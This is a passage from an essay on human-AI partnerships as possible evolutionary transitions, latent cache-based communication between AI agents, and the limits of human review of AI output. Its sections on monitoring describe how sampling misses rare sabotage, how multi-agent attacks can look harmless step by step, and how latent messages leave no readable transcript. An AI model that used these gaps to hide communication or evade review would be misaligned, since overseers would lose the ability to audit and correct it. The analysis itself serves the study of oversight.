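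How the genes moved helps show when people might be in a similar position. A cell usually has many mitochondria but only one nucleus. When a mitochondrion breaks open, some of its DNA can enter the nucleus, and the cell survives because it has other mitochondria. DNA moves the other way much less often, because a cell whose nucleus breaks open generally dies. Once the nucleus has a working copy of a gene, the mitochondria can lose theirs without harm. Over hundreds of millions of years, repeated transfers moved most of the mitochondria's genes into the nucleus, and the nucleus did not have to be more capable in any general sense for this to happen.

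A large organisation built around one AI system resembles a cell with its mitochondria. The system can record how each employee does the job and keeps running when any one of them leaves, but no employee could take away a copy of what it holds. A person with a personal assistant is in a different position, because that pair ends when the person dies and can have a successor only if the person has a child. The comparison with mitochondria is therefore a better warning for employees of a heavily automated company than for a family with a capable assistant.

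Other transitions produced no ruling part. No gene controls a chromosome, and no ant directs a colony. In every case that Rainey lists, the parts lost their independence, but one partner came to rule in only some of them, so biology only partly supports the premise that the abler part comes to direct the whole. The division of labour that he and Hochberg imagine would also leave people with some power. If parents decide whether to have a child and whether to hand down the assistant, they control the composite's reproduction, which is one of the three functions that Rainey connects with control. They would lose that power if a law made handing down the assistant compulsory, or if the AI influenced their decision so much that the choice was theirs only in name.

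### A translator, a family and a firm

A translator who uses a chatbot for every contract, for planning her week and for disputes with her landlord has a partnership that differs from other people's, because the chatbot keeps notes on her preferences. The partnership may even affect how many children she has, for example by raising her income. But her daughter doesn't inherit it. When the daughter opens an account, she gets the same model as any other new user, with no saved notes. The developer can also replace the model for all customers on the same day. Such partnerships vary but aren't passed on, so natural selection can't build on their differences, however much the translator depends on the chatbot.

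Suppose the translator's assistant runs on her own device and has collected twenty years of notes about the family's health, money and ways of studying. She gives each child a copy at age ten, and the copy keeps learning and eventually passes to the grandchildren. If thousands of families did this, the partnerships between person and assistant would vary, and the differences would be inherited. The partnerships would evolve as units if those differences also affected how many children received copies.

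If parents passed their assistants on to their children, the assistants that spread would be those whose users had more children and reliably gave each child a copy, whether or not the users lived better. An assistant that encouraged a gifted daughter to train for many years and have a small family late could do her a lot of good and still become rarer. But while the custom was voluntary, any parent could stop passing an assistant on by buying a different one, which no cell can do with its mitochondria.

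Rainey also considers firms in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. He suggests that AI could change this by holding a company's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions in a form that people can copy. For example, a delivery company in Leeds might use an AI system to plan routes, hire drivers and decide whom to promote. Investors could install a copy of the system in Bristol, where it would recruit new staff and soon run a similar business. If the Bristol firm did well, someone could copy its system again, including whatever it had learned since. Firms that produced successful copies would become more common, so the population of firms would meet all three conditions without humans having to reproduce.

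Franchises already do some of this with manuals and inspections. But a manual contains mainly rules, while an AI system could also carry over much of the judgement a good manager uses in cases the rules don't cover. Copies would then resemble their parents more closely, so h² would be higher.

The staff would have a weak position in such a firm. Rainey expects the firm to select, train and keep people to the extent that they comply with the AI's routines. Staff would also be less permanent than mitochondria, which a cell inherits from its parent cell. The Bristol firm's drivers would not come from its parent in Leeds. They are more like the glowing bacteria that each generation of bobtail squid has to collect afresh from the sea. Only the AI would make the offspring firm resemble its parent. Drivers could resign more easily than a mitochondrion could leave a cell, but the firm could replace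 any one of them as long as it could find other drivers.

People would still govern this firm from outside as long as investors decided which companies to copy. The investors would play the same role as the researchers who picked out the yellow wells. That would change if AI systems also decided when to found a new company and where to find the money, because the composite would then control its own reproduction.

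### How well does the biology fit?

Human generations are slow, which is a strong objection to the inherited assistant. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, while 35 human generations, at about 27 years each, would take about 950 years. Suppose assistants pass from mother to daughter, and women with one version have 1.1 daughters on average while women with another have 1.0. Starting from equal numbers, the first version would outnumber the second by only 2.6 to 1 after ten generations, or 270 years. Developers now replace their models within months, so the technology would change beyond recognition long before selection had much effect.

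Rainey's remark that dependence on AI can build up quickly only partly answers the objection, because habits formed within one lifetime are learning, not evolution. Firms are a better answer because investors could copy a successful one several times in a year, so the composite would not have to wait for anyone to grow up. The objection therefore makes the family an unlikely route for the coming centuries but does little to rule out the firm.

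Another objection is that engineers design AI rather than breed it. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* concedes that with AI the line between evolution and design would remain blurred, and that it would be hard to say what counts as reproduction. But purpose alone does not rule out evolution, because the three conditions do not require changes to arise by chance. Dog breeders knew what they wanted, and dogs still evolved because puppies resembled their parents.

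Design can disrupt heredity. If a developer overwrites every family's assistant with a new version, or a head office sends the same update to every copied firm, the inherited differences vanish and selection has to start again. Design also lets a company or government rewrite both the AI and the rules for copying it, which had no counterpart in the evolution of mitochondria. That outside party, rather than the human or the AI, might then govern the composite. Rainey's fear in 2023 that states or religious groups would tamper with what parents hand down points to the same possibility, that some people would govern others through the inherited AI.

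Much of the wider debate is about societies rather than pairs or firms. In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) asks whether human society is itself going through a transition in individuality, and looks for signs of one over the past 12,000 years. In that time, the largest political unit grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion. Hunter-gatherers had two to four occupations, the first Mesopotamian cities had more than ten, and a current list for the United States has 5,412. Since those first cities, hardly any small group has had the skills to leave and survive entirely on its own. Carmel hypothesises that a transition driven by culture and technology is under way, but the idea still needs a detailed theory and further tests. He notes that it would differ from the biological transitions. Division of labour in ant colonies and bodies began with reproduction, but even a society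 of a billion people has no caste that reproduces for everyone else. People also belong to several groups at once, unlike cells, which each belong to one body.

In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (2023), the biologist Daniel McShea doubts that human society has undergone such a transition. He argues that people belong to overlapping groups, such as his own family, tennis club and university department, so selection has no clearly bounded unit to act on. Human specialists can also change trades, unlike muscle cells. Finally, selection on a whole tends to remove parts from its members, as it removed genes from mitochondria, and he finds little sign of this in people.

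His remaining reason applies most directly to AI. Entities can win under selection by lasting longer, growing, or leaving offspring, and he expects only the third to produce the complex adaptations of a true individual. A stand of aspen that spreads across a hillside wins by growing. AI companies in 2026 also compete mostly by growing, since a company that goes from a million users to a billion has become larger without leaving offspring.

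Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, considers this the decisive objection to treating societies as new individuals. He accepts that people now depend on one another more than ever, but mutual dependence does not give a society offspring. The same reasoning weakens one of the early signs that Rainey and Hochberg point to, people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions. That reliance shows that people would find it hard to leave the combination, but not that it reproduces.

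Rainey largely agrees with these critics about societies, which is why his firms matter so much to the argument. They would have offspring, and their boundaries would be clearer than a culture's. But the drivers in Bristol would still go home to their families and could take another job, so McShea's points about overlapping and reversible roles would apply to the human part of the firm, though less to its AI. Rainey offers the copied firm as a possibility and names no company that works this way. People could look for firms that start others that inherit their methods, and a population of such firms would be real evidence for his view.

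Other researchers define a major transition more broadly, to include any fundamental change in how information passes from one generation to the next. ProSocial World's *Evolving AI*, the announcement of a meeting at Harvard on 8–10 October 2026, places AI in the same class as the origin of cells and of human language. AI might well qualify under this definition, as writing arguably did, without people becoming parts of a larger organism. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), the introduction to a collection of articles on the subject, describes the whole field as still largely speculative and places McShea's article last to emphasise the point.

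Even a human–AI composite that met every biological condition might not think as a single unit. Shi, supplementing Rainey and Hochberg's work, describes five levels at which a person's thinking can be bound up with an AI. At the lowest, the person can drop the tool without changing any habits. Common uses today reach the second level, where the AI organises information and the person still sets the goals and judges the results. At the highest, the human and the AI jointly keep a memory of events, use it for many kinds of task, and correct it according to the person's aims. Shi says this level has not been established. Heavy use alone is not enough for shared thinking, since a driver may be lost without a satnav yet share no memory or purpose with it.

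People could lose control to a human–AI composite that had no thoughts of its own, and it would have no mind for them to persuade. The nucleus regulates the mitochondrion without thinking, and a firm could select its staff for compliance without having a mind. A shared mind might give people more influence, because on Shi's account the human's goals and corrections would form part of how it worked. Researchers could test whether one was developing by checking whether a person's recollections change the AI's records, and whether what the AI retrieves later changes how that person remembers and reasons. For now, most of that exchange takes place in words, which AI systems can produce far faster than anyone can read them.

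## Will human language become a minor channel?

AI systems use words with one another as well as with people, though their design does not require it. In *Life After Language*, a 2023 post on his blog Ribbonfarm, the essayist Venkatesh Rao predicted that machines would come to share information in codes of their own, "closer to a mind-meld than communication". Human language would shrink to a "last-mile" link to people, like the final stretch of cable between a telephone network and a house.

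Rao thought a good AI would adapt a message to what each person knows. He started from a cartoon in which one office worker's AI expands a few bullet points into a polished email and the recipient's AI reduces it to bullet points again, a joke he thought unfair because the two workers know different things. He also expected machines to communicate with each other mostly for purposes other than carrying messages between people, and their codes to develop independently as they did so. Each person would meanwhile work out a private way of talking to an assistant, so the world might end up with "8 billion private languages". Without machines in between, people would mostly make small talk, express affection and gesture. Rao was not alarmed by this, although he has built his life around language.

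His argument contains three claims:

- Machines will mostly use other codes among themselves.
- Human language will survive mainly for dealing with machines.
- People will lose a shared language.

Any of these could come true without the others. If machines alone changed how they communicate, people could go on talking to one another as before but would find it harder to understand or correct what the machines were doing together.

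### How a model turns numbers into words

A language model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that adjust each one based on the tokens before it. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, write the last step as softmax(hW), where h is the final vector and W is a grid of numbers with one column for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying h by W gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

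Picking a token discards information. Suppose a model is identifying the author of an anonymous letter and assigns "Anna" a probability of 55 per cent and "Boris" 40 per cent. If it writes "Anna", a second model that reads the text receives the name but not how close the probabilities were. The first model could add that Boris is also likely, but each extra token takes time. The first model retains more of this information in its key-value cache, a store of its earlier work. For each token and layer, the cache holds a key, which helps determine when later tokens draw on that entry, and a value, which is the information they receive.

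Zou and colleagues calculate that, for a model with four billion parameters, one vector could hold as much information as about 236 tokens. Their figure matches a calculation in which each of the vector's 2,560 numbers has three possible values and each token comes from a vocabulary of about 152,000. A token then holds as much information as 10.86 of those numbers, and 2,560 divided by 10.86 is about 236. This is an upper limit, and a second model may use very little of the information.

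A model can also reason alone without words. In a 2024 method called Coconut, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input, without choosing a token. Researchers call this latent reasoning. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that it beats reasoning in words on several tasks. Latent communication applies the same idea to two or more models, which exchange vectors or caches instead of text.

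### Experiments without words

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) had one model pass its cache to a different model. Without changing either language model, they trained a small network, the fuser, to translate the sender's keys and values into a form the receiver could use and add them to the receiver's own. The receiver, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters, then answered questions from four multiple-choice tests. For comparison, the receiver instead read an analysis of each question written by the sender.

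With three senders, the cache beat the written analysis by an average of 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points. It was also faster. In one pairing, the text method took about 1.6 seconds a question, including 1.3 seconds for the sender to write 80 tokens, while the cache method took less than half a second.

Most of the improvement, however, did not require a different model. In that pairing, the receiver averaged 37 per cent alone and 48 per cent with the sender's cache. It still reached 46 per cent when Fu and colleagues used a copy of the receiver as the sender, so the different sender accounted for only about 2 of the 11 points gained. Training the receiver by itself on the same material brought it to about 42 per cent.

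Zou and colleagues avoided the need for a translator by making all the agents copies of one model. In their system, LatentMAS, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver worked in sequence. Each produced up to 80 vectors of latent reasoning and passed its cache to the next, and only the solver wrote text. In a second arrangement, specialists in mathematics, science and programming reported to a summariser. Over nine tests, agents that shared caches were on average more accurate than agents that exchanged text, by 2.8 per cent in the sequence and 4.6 per cent in the second arrangement. They were also about four times as fast and produced 71 to 84 per cent fewer tokens. The gain in accuracy was uneven. On school mathematics problems, for example, agents built on a model with four billion parameters scored 89.8 per cent with text and 88.2 per cent with shared caches.

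A receiver can score higher without using what the sender worked out. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving LatentMAS's receiver a cache from the wrong question. On standard mathematics and science tests, the swap made so little difference that they could rule out a benefit from the right cache as large as the 2.8 points Zou and colleagues had reported. On medical exam questions, wiping the cache lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, but using a cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver evidently did better with a well-formed cache, almost regardless of which question it came from.

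The receiver could have answered those questions by itself, but Cheng and colleagues also tried questions that it could not. They made up lists pairing four invented names with invented signal words, showed each list only to the sender, and asked the receiver which name went with a given word. With the right cache, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache made from an irrelevant list, it was right about 24 per cent of the time, roughly what guessing among four names would give. When they substituted the cache from another question, it chose the answer to that other question about 64 per cent of the time. Latent communication can therefore carry facts from one model to another, although the released version of Cache-to-Cache showed no detectable transfer of this kind in the same test.

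Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, ran a similar check on smaller samples and got more mixed results. On difficult mathematics problems, messages raised the smaller model's score by 15 points. Messages about a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, so the other 6.7 depended on the right content. With a larger model, most of the gain came from receiving any message at all.

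Researchers had met this problem before, with codes that machines invented. From about 2016 they trained small networks to solve tasks together, and the networks developed signals that people could not read. In 2019 Ryan Lowe and colleagues showed that a sender's signals could depend on what it observed even when the receiver ignored them, and that common measures of communication did not detect this. At a hackathon in early 2025, two voice agents identified each other as AI and switched from English to sounds like an old modem's. This was less significant than it seemed, because their programmers had told them to switch and the sounds encoded ordinary text.

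Experiments so far provide good evidence that latent messages are faster than text, but weaker evidence that they are more accurate. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) cites a controlled study by Wenzel (2026) in which latent messages matched text but never did better. Speed may be reason enough to adopt them, since companies pay for computing time and four agents that finish in a quarter of the time cost much less to run.

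### Why machines might keep using English

Brian Slesinsky, a reader of Rao's essay, gave several reasons why machines might end up using English with each other. Models have an enormous amount of English to learn from, and no new machine language has a comparable archive. Companies that build different models already have English in common and needn't agree on a replacement. A model can read what earlier versions wrote, and later versions will be able to read what it writes. Engineers can follow an English log when something goes wrong. And if two companies' agents do business with each other, a court may want to see the record.

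Later research supports him on compatibility. Deng and colleagues gave one copy of a small model passages that contained the answers to questions, and gave another copy the same passages with the answers blanked out. The second copy answered 18 per cent of the questions correctly without help. After a little training, it could consult the first copy's cache alongside its own and did about as well as if it had read the full passages. When the researchers replaced its stored keys with the most similar ones it had produced while reading other texts, it got every question wrong. A nearly correct cache may therefore be useless, whereas people can usually understand a sentence with a wrong word in it.

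Sharing between models from different families failed in every version that Deng and colleagues tried. Fu and colleagues did connect different families, but they had to train a fuser for each pair. Ten models form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225, and engineers would probably have to repeat much of the training whenever a company replaced a model. The training may not carry over to new tasks either. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), agents learned to exchange useful latent messages on one kind of task, but the channel at first gave no detectable benefit on others. Any model that can read English can accept an instruction from any other without such preparation.

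Words also let an agent withhold information. Suppose a buyer tells her agent to offer £8,000 for a used car and go no higher than £10,000. In a written negotiation, the agent can state the offer and leave out the limit. If it sent its cache instead, the dealer's agent could receive traces of both numbers. *Hidden Messages* warns that a latent message may hold sensitive information even though no person can read it. Agents that work for different owners therefore have a reason to prefer language that copies of one model with one owner usually lack.

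Evans and colleagues report that when developers train a model by rewarding it only for correct answers, its written reasoning becomes more like a conversation, with different points of view that question and check one another. They also report that strengthening this pattern makes models more accurate on hard problems. These findings are another sign that words suit machine reasoning. But the models reasoned in text, so the findings show that some ways of using words work better than others, without showing whether words work better than vectors.

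Auditing matters most for people's ability to keep control. Latent communication leaves no transcript that a person can read. LatentMAS has a "debug mode" that converts its latent reasoning into text, but an auditor who relied on it would have to trust that the conversion left nothing important out. An investigation like METR's into the attack on Hugging Face would be much harder if the agents had swapped caches. Xie and Alanwar argue on other grounds that language belongs at a model's boundary and not in its internal workings. People with severe aphasia, for instance, lose most of their language but can still do arithmetic and work out what others are thinking. They accept that moving language out of a model's reasoning would make the model harder to audit. (A transcript, of course, only helps people who can grasp the ideas in it.)

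In late 2026, agents still communicate in text. Deng and colleagues write that agents exchange natural language in every deployed system of the kind they study, and *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) says the same. Neither group of researchers can see inside every company, so their claims cover only systems that outsiders know about. The common standards, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (which connects models to tools and data) and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, also pass structured text. Developers generally say that their models' written reasoning is still mostly readable and useful for spotting misbehaviour, but that it does not always reflect what the model computed and that further training could make it harder to read.

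Rao's first claim is therefore technically plausible but has not come true. Latent communication will probably spread first among identical agents within a single company, because their caches are compatible, there is no trading partner to hide information from, and the company keeps the savings. Outsiders also have the least access to such systems, so a company could switch from words to caches without anyone else noticing. English is much more likely to remain in use between companies and wherever the law requires an explanation.

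### Talk as joint action

Rao's second claim, that people will need language mainly for their machines, assumes a particular view of what language is for. One reader objected that the essay treated language as a pipe for moving information from one head to another, and linked to an article by the linguist Mark Dingemanse. The article, *The space between our heads* (Dingemanse, 2020), is about devices that would connect brains directly. People who promote such devices hope to remove the doubt and ambiguity of ordinary talk, but Dingemanse thinks that removing that doubt and ambiguity is the problem.

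His two main reasons are that language is selective, so people can decide which of their thoughts to make public, and negotiable, so a listener can ask what the speaker meant, correct a mistake, agree or refuse. An earlier chapter, *Brain-to-brain interfaces and the role of language in distributing agency* (Dingemanse, 2017), describes language as a way of organising joint agency, in which several people act together and share responsibility for what they do.

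Two people carrying a sofa downstairs show what he means. One says "Ready?", and the other says "Hang on", shifts her grip, and then says "OK". The words contain hardly any information compared with what each person sees and feels, but they settle who is waiting for whom, and after "OK" each can hold the other to the plan. A direct feed from one person's nerves to the other's would transmit far more data without showing whether either had agreed to lift.

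People do this kind of checking constantly. In a 2015 study of informal conversation in twelve languages, Dingemanse and his colleagues found that someone asked for clarification about once every 1.4 minutes. People need to check because they share fewer meanings than they realise. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different ideas of a common noun such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that others had the same idea. In their essay *Super-cooperators*, the psychologist Gary Lupyan and the philosopher Andy Clark also doubt that clear, direct telepathy is likely, but they are hopeful about other uses of links between brains. Dingemanse expects that anyone who improved such links enough for people to cooperate through them would end up rebuilding something like language.

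This is a good reply to the idea that a faster channel would make talk between people obsolete. It also suggests that an AI assistant can't take over all of a person's conversations. An assistant can draft a promise or an apology, but either counts for little unless the person stands behind it. But the reply holds only as long as people make decisions together. If machines came to run the workplace, the household budget and the local council, people would have less to agree about, and Rao's picture of small talk and affection would look more realistic. The fate of conversation would then depend far more on who held power than on better channels.

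By a rough estimate, people are still far from writing as many words to chatbots as they speak. OpenAI counted about 2.6 billion messages a day to ChatGPT in July 2025. At a generous 100 words a message, that is about 260 billion words a day. A 2007 study found that students in the United States and Mexico spoke about 16,000 words a day. If people worldwide average even half of that, they speak more than 60 trillion words a day, and ChatGPT's users wrote about 0.4 per cent as many. Chatbot use has grown since, but it would have had to grow more than two-hundredfold to equal speech.

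Machines have entered written communication much faster. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues examined the vocabulary of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5 per cent of those from 2024. Those authors were still writing in a human language for other scientists, so their use of language models does not match Rao's picture of language as something people keep mainly for talking to machines.

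### Private languages or one bland one?

The evidence so far mostly suggests that people's ways of speaking are becoming more alike, rather than drifting apart as they should if Rao is right that people will lose a shared language. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed transcripts of hundreds of thousands of academic talks on YouTube and podcast episodes. After ChatGPT's release, speakers abruptly began to use words it favours, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "swift", more often. Scripted lectures might contain these words because a chatbot wrote them, but the researchers also found the change in unscripted podcast conversation. Xie and Alanwar cite this work as evidence that language models have joined the community that maintains human language.

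People have always picked up words from radio, films and one another, and using a few new words doesn't amount to a new way of thinking. Other evidence suggests that AI's effect can go beyond vocabulary. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, some with an AI that suggested how to continue. The Indian participants wrote more like the Americans when they had the suggestions. In research that Xie and Alanwar describe, no model showed as much diversity in its concepts as a human population, and training models to follow people's preferences reduced that diversity further.

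These studies cover only the first few years of chatbots, when most people used a handful of nearly identical ones. Assistants that remember their users for decades might have a different effect. People who frequently talk to each other develop a shorthand. In one experiment, pairs had to identify abstract figures from descriptions. One pair first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", and after several rounds called it "the ice skater". In similar experiments with drawings, outsiders could not understand the marks a pair had settled on. Someone who keeps the same assistant for years could easily end up with hundreds of such abbreviations.

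A shorthand of this kind adds to a common language, as a family's private jokes do. Replacing the common language would be much harder. A 20-year-old American knows about 42,000 dictionary words, and they are worth learning because millions of other people know them too. Another of Rao's readers compared his prediction with the history of Lisp, a programming language that makes it easy for programmers to create small languages of their own. The reader wrote that many did so, but when other people had to work with the code, someone eventually rewrote it in a more standard language.

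Rao's best answer is that if AI can translate anyone's private way of speaking into anyone else's, a person no longer gains much from speaking as others do. In a milder version, people with good live translation might stop learning foreign languages. Commenters on Rao's essay warned that if the machines failed, everyone would be left shouting "mutually incoherent symbols", and that until then a corporation would control each person's ability to be understood.

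People in that position would do badly on the exit test, because nobody could give up the translator without losing the ability to talk to almost everyone else. They would also struggle to control it. Anyone who wanted to organise a strike or object to how the translator worked would have to do so through the translator, with no easy way to check whether "I refuse" had reached the other side as "I would rather not". People who still share a language can at least check with each other directly.

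## Could AI think on scales people cannot follow?

A plain English record of what machines do is useful only if people can read it in time, get through all of it and understand it. Any one of these conditions can fail on its own. A trading program may buy and sell before anyone can look at a screen. A lone auditor could check a simple invoice in a minute but could not get through a million of them, and most people could not understand a page of advanced mathematics however long they had. Machine thought could likewise be too fast, too much or too strange for people to follow. People can slow down a fast system or divide up a large amount of work, but neither helps much with an idea that nobody can understand.

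The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew similar distinctions in *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance across many general fields far exceeds that of anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than other animals. Bostrom thought any of these could eventually build the other two.

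Nick Bostrom estimates that a mind running 10,000 times faster than a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Computer hardware could allow such a gap, since a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second and a processor runs through about two billion cycles, though one cycle accomplishes much less than the comparison suggests. The fast mind would still think ordinary human thoughts, and a person could follow any of them from a recording. Speed alone is a problem mainly when someone has to step in before an action takes effect. A collective superintelligence would more likely produce too much to read, and a quality superintelligence might produce ideas too strange to understand.

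### How many readers would 30,000 agents need?

According to figures published by Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026 (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). The number of people needed to read everything these agents write depends on how much they write, so the calculation below uses assumed rates.

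Reading everything that 30,000 AI agents write could take roughly 227,000 full-time employees. Suppose an agent produces 50 tokens, or about 37.5 words, a second while it is writing, and spends a fifth of its time writing and the rest waiting for programs to run. It then averages 7.5 words a second, or 450 a minute. If a person reads 250 words a minute, keeping up with one agent takes 1.8 people reading without a break. Agents run for all 168 hours of the week and an employee works 40, so each agent needs 1.8 × 168/40, or about 7.6, full-time readers.

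The assumptions could easily be wrong by a large factor. If agents wrote for only 5 per cent of the time, and people read only a tenth of the text, about 5,700 readers would be enough. On the other hand, nobody reads code or technical argument at 250 words a minute and takes it in. (If the agents exchanged caches instead of text, there would be nothing to read.)

A different calculation doesn't require guessing how much the agents write. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. Spending ten seconds on each would take a person 2.8 million hours, or a month's work for about 16,500 people.

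In practice people look at very little of the agents' activity. An automated monitor checks every action before it runs, usually within seconds, and has blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system examines the activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of those reach a human.

Reading only a sample of transcripts isn't necessarily reckless, since tax offices don't audit every return. If a fault occurs in a fraction p of transcripts, the chance that none of n randomly chosen transcripts contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example, people need to read about 3/p transcripts, however many exist in total. That is feasible for a fault that occurs in one transcript in a thousand, which takes about 3,000 readings to find, but a fault that occurs in one in a million takes about three million.

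Random sampling therefore finds common faults at almost any volume but tends to miss rare ones, and a serious act of sabotage might happen only once. Sampling also works only if a reader can recognise the fault from a single transcript. In an operation like the attack on Hugging Face, many agents might each do something that looks harmless on its own. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic designed its monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. But people who rely on such monitoring depend on one set of machines to select what they read about another.

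### Code that arrives faster than people can review it

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied such a change at a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they each completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reads before it is added. The data covered 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

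By the end, the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI, and output per developer had roughly doubled. The total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
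| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Colleagues reviewed more than twice as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, but the number they left unreviewed grew about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. Colleagues reviewed 89 of the original 100 and left 11, compared with about 211 reviewed and 99 left in April 2026. AI-written code may also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

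The company suffered no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the days after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects and barely capture how hard the code will be to maintain. They also chose an unusually favourable company, with no limit on what engineers could spend on AI tools.

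Code review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code among the people who have to work on it, which those measures don't capture. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects. They quote an Anthropic employee who sometimes realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They think the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts can't understand. The software company's experience fits that view, since nothing suggests that a competent engineer couldn't have understood its new code given enough time.

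### Crumbs from the table

In 2000, *Nature* published "Catching crumbs from the table", a very short story by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. In it, ordinary people could not follow leading science even with more time. The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Enhanced people, called metahumans, now do all the leading science and share it through direct digital links between their brains. Ordinary scientists interpret the results by studying translations of metahuman papers, taking metahuman devices apart, or scanning metahuman laboratories from a distance.

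These scientists are left behind in the strict sense. Metahumans don't need their work, and the scientists understand only fragments of what metahumans do and can't influence it. They are not badly off, since they share the benefits of metahuman inventions. The editorial argues that their work is worthwhile, and ends with a reminder that humans no smarter than them invented the technology that made metahumans possible.

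The story leaves open why ordinary scientists fell behind. Perhaps no human could ever grasp metahuman ideas, or perhaps the ideas arrive too quickly and in poor translation. The interpreters recover some results, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. Philosophers disagree about whether there could be ideas that no human could ever grasp.

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn defined the drastic possibility precisely. He called a mind cognitively closed to a property or a theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property or theory. A rat is closed to things that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey to things that a person can grasp, so it would be surprising if people were closed to nothing. McGinn thought he had found an example in the link between brain and consciousness. Introspection shows people their experiences but not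 their brains, and examining a brain shows them only tissue. He argued that any concept they form to explain the tissue will also be physical. He did not consider the link supernatural, and thought that a different kind of mind might find it quite simple.

The physicist David Deutsch took the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he called people universal explainers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

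1. Any universal computer can carry out whatever computation another computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with pencil and paper is a universal computer in this sense.
3. Other minds also work by computation, so they can differ from human minds only in their programs, speed and memory.
4. People can learn new ways of thinking, and can build tools that add speed and memory.
5. No explanation is therefore permanently beyond them.

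McGinn's comparison with animals is weaker than it looks. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey cannot even understand a question about electrons, whereas people do understand the question about consciousness. McGinn could reply that understanding a question is easier than having the concepts its answer requires. But a problem closed to human minds also feels just like one that nobody has solved yet. Many nineteenth-century biologists thought that chemistry could never account for life, and they were wrong. McGinn's argument also depends on the fact that people learn about consciousness and about brains in two separate ways, and nothing similar is true of a chess strategy or a mathematical proof.

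Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from carrying out a computation to understanding it. A clerk with enough paper could do by hand the arithmetic a language model uses to choose its next token. For a model with four billion parameters, this takes about four billion multiplications, so a clerk doing one a second without sleep would need about 127 years. He would then have the right token without understanding why it was right. Deutsch could answer that people understand things by inventing explanations rather than by executing programs. If so, the universality of computers doesn't guarantee that people can always invent the explanation they need. The condition of "enough time" also matters because people live for only about 80 years. If an explanation took three centuries to learn, no individual could learn it all, though a community might divide it among its members.

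A more modest position seems better supported than either of these. People may be able to understand some ideas in principle but not have enough time to learn them, so how strange an idea seems would depend partly on how much study it takes. Researchers can test this by measuring how much experts learn from a machine that already outperforms them.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In 2017 it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Its advantage evidently came more from how well it evaluated positions than from how many it examined, so it is a fair example of thinking of superhuman quality in one very narrow field.

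Lisa Schut and her colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of this judgement and teach it to people. They compared AlphaZero's internal numbers along the line of play it preferred with those along a worse line from the same position. They treated any consistent difference as a candidate concept. They dropped concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples, and those that already showed up strongly in games between top human players.

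Four grandmasters, all among the world's best players, took part in the teaching experiment. They first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices, without any explanation in words, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new positions than on the first set, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

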